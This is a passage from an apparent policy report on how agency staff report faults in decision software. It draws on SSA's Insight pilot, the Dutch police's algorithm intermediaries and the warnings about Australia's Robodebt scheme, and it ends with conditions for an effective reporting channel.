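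Such people can recognise a legal error in a draft and write the code to look for it. In most of the other systems described here, an officer has to explain the problem to a developer who has never decided a case. The office could also build on its earlier work on why judges' decisions came back on appeal. It had found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent and typically came from shortcuts that usually gave the right result, and it had made hundreds of changes to the procedural manual. This work mattered because software can't check whether a decision follows a rule that people interpret in several ways.

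In January 2017, the office began a voluntary pilot. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), 46 analysts, or 83% of those with access, used the software on 660 decisions. Most of those who gave feedback called its warnings accurate and useful, and more than 70% said they would use it again. The office then offered it to all its analysts and studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months:

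| | Analysts who used Insight | Analysts who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst over quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Cases also took 4.7 fewer days on average with Insight. These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and better analysts may have chosen it more often. For example, careful analysts might have 10% of their cases sent back and others 25%, whatever software they use. If each group handled 1,000 cases, and the careful analysts used Insight on 80% of theirs while the others used it on 30%, about 14% of the Insight cases would come back, compared with 22% of the rest. That gap would be nearly as large as the one SSA found, even though the software had no effect.

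A second internal study found that more than 86% of Insight's warnings about two kinds of error were correct, but that figure doesn't show how many errors Insight missed.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General also found gaps in how SSA ran the program. The appeals office stopped tracking Insight's performance after five months because staff had to update the reports by hand. Some users said Insight's warnings were inaccurate, and the office had never asked SSA's policy department whether the warnings correctly identified policy breaches. If an appeals lawyer had misread a rule, Insight could have repeated that mistake in every hearing office in the country.

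That last gap may have arisen because the team worked quietly. A small team that avoids attention can respond to its users quickly, but it also avoids people who might object for good reasons. SSA later made Insight mandatory for staff who write fully favourable hearing decisions, and a different office took over the software. By then, the people receiving complaints no longer worked beside everyone making them, so the agency needed a more formal channel. SSA agreed to develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals and to have the policy department review the warnings.

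### Translators between officers and developers

Most agencies can't staff every project with people who understand both the law and the code. They can instead ask someone to translate between legal experts and developers, but then each group learns only what the translator passes on.

Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva spent 31 months studying the Dutch police as they introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers had to explain its predictions to police managers. At first, they mainly passed the predictions on. Later they interpreted them, and then they began to select which ones to present. The officers couldn't find out how the algorithm had reached its results, and eventually they replaced its predictions with their own judgement.

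The officers' judgement may well have been better than the algorithm's, but nobody else could tell which one a patrol was following. If a patrol acting on an officer's idea caught a burglar, managers might credit the algorithm, and if the patrol found nothing, they might blame it. Developers who asked managers how well the algorithm was doing would have received an answer that mixed its results with the officers'.

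The study followed information from the algorithm to its users, but reports going the other way could suffer from the same problem. If ten officers told a liaison about errors in a benefits system, seven might describe the same missing document and three might each describe a different error. A liaison trying to be helpful might send the developer one clear request about the document. If two of the other three errors came from a serious fault in how the system matches people to their records, the developer would never hear about it.

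Translators also need to know the work. A police software developer told Veale and colleagues that some precincts gave the job of checking the predicted maps to someone who wasn't quite qualified. Larger and richer forces could afford better-qualified people, so forces used the same software under different conditions.

An agency can limit the filtering by keeping the officer's original words and attaching the translator's summary to them. The developer should be able to contact the officer, who should be able to see how the translator described the problem. For systems like the Dutch one, the agency could save both the algorithm's prediction and the version that reached the patrols, then compare how often each was right.

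### Warnings about Robodebt

Even a clear report to the right person may not stop a harmful system. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian department that is now Services Australia used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid income support. The scheme compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with tax office records of their annual income. If recipients didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the department could spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

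In an invented case, a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims income support for the second half. The system averages her income over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $500 a fortnight. It therefore counts $6,500 as earned while she was on income support and calculates a debt, although she correctly reported earning nothing in those months. Ana lost her rent supplement through the same kind of mistake, but the student has to pay money back.

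Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer who dealt with these debts at the department. She later told a royal commission, a public inquiry that can take evidence under oath, that she had warned the department about debts that people did not owe. In early 2017, she took her concerns to its secretary, the most senior official, who could have ordered a review. The department kept the scheme going until November 2019.

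There were other warnings besides Taylor's. In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that debts based on averaged income would not be consistent with the legislation. In 2018, a law firm reached a similar view in draft advice that was never made final. The government had also counted on large savings from the scheme in its budget, so any official who accepted the criticism would have had to tell ministers that those savings depended on unlawful debts.

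The royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was neither fair nor legal. By then, the government had agreed to repay or cancel the unlawful debts of hundreds of thousands of people.

Sworn evidence is stronger than an anonymous interview in some ways, because the witness gives her name, lawyers can question her, and an inquiry can compare her account with emails from the time. Taylor's experience shows that an agency can receive a correct report at its highest level and still continue the program. It can't show how often agencies ignore good reports, because an inquiry into a disaster looks for warnings that turned out to be right and doesn't count warnings in other programs that managers investigated and found to be mistaken.

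Taylor had already noticed the problem, so better training for officers would not have fixed it. A more useful safeguard would have been a rule that the department must stop raising a type of debt once someone seriously questions whether it is lawful, and resume only after an independent lawyer has answered in writing. A sample review could have added to the pressure. If reviewers had obtained payslips for a few hundred randomly chosen people and recalculated their debts, the department would have had an error rate harder to dismiss than one officer's opinion.

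### Conditions for an effective report

These cases suggest several conditions for a working staff feedback loop, but no study covered here has tested them by giving some officers a better way to report problems than others.

Officers need time to report problems. Ho and colleagues' review of quality assurance in US agencies cites a 2008 survey in which 65% of asylum officers said they didn't have enough time to decide cases thoroughly. Officers this short of time are unlikely to spend half an hour documenting a software fault, especially if managers count only completed cases. An agency could count a well-documented report towards an officer's target, or let the officer record a problem with one click and have someone call back for the details.

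Officers also need a prompt reply from a named recipient. Ho and colleagues recommend that feedback to people who decide cases arrive while they still remember the case, and that it include support staff. The same reasoning applies to replies from developers. An officer who hears nothing has to guess whether the report was wrong, whether the developer is working on it, or whether anybody read it.

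Protection matters most when a report would embarrass the agency or expose the officer. Veale and colleagues didn't record their interviews, name the countries or keep their handwritten notes, partly because recording might have made people less frank. The interviewees were mostly developers and managers, who have more influence than a case worker. An officer who has been altering scores to keep a foster child in a stable home needs a way to explain this without risking their job, or the agency will keep using false data. One option is a confidential report to an auditor outside the program, as long as the auditor can tell the developer about the fault without identifying the officer.

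A report must also be able to reach someone with the authority to change or stop the system. No developer could fix the payment rule that rewards foster parents when children get worse, and suspending a whole program may require a minister's decision. Staff at the US veterans' agency have complained to visiting advocates and to Congress about missed evidence, which can be a sign that internal reports don't lead to a decision.

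An agency can test its reporting channel without waiting for a scandal. It could ask a few officers to report faults that the developer already knows about, without telling the staff who handle reports that it is a test, and measure how long each report takes to get an answer. When reviewers find errors in a random sample, it could also ask the officers who dealt with those claims whether they had noticed anything wrong. If the officers had noticed half of the errors but reported almost none, the agency would know that the problem was the reporting rather than the officers' judgement.
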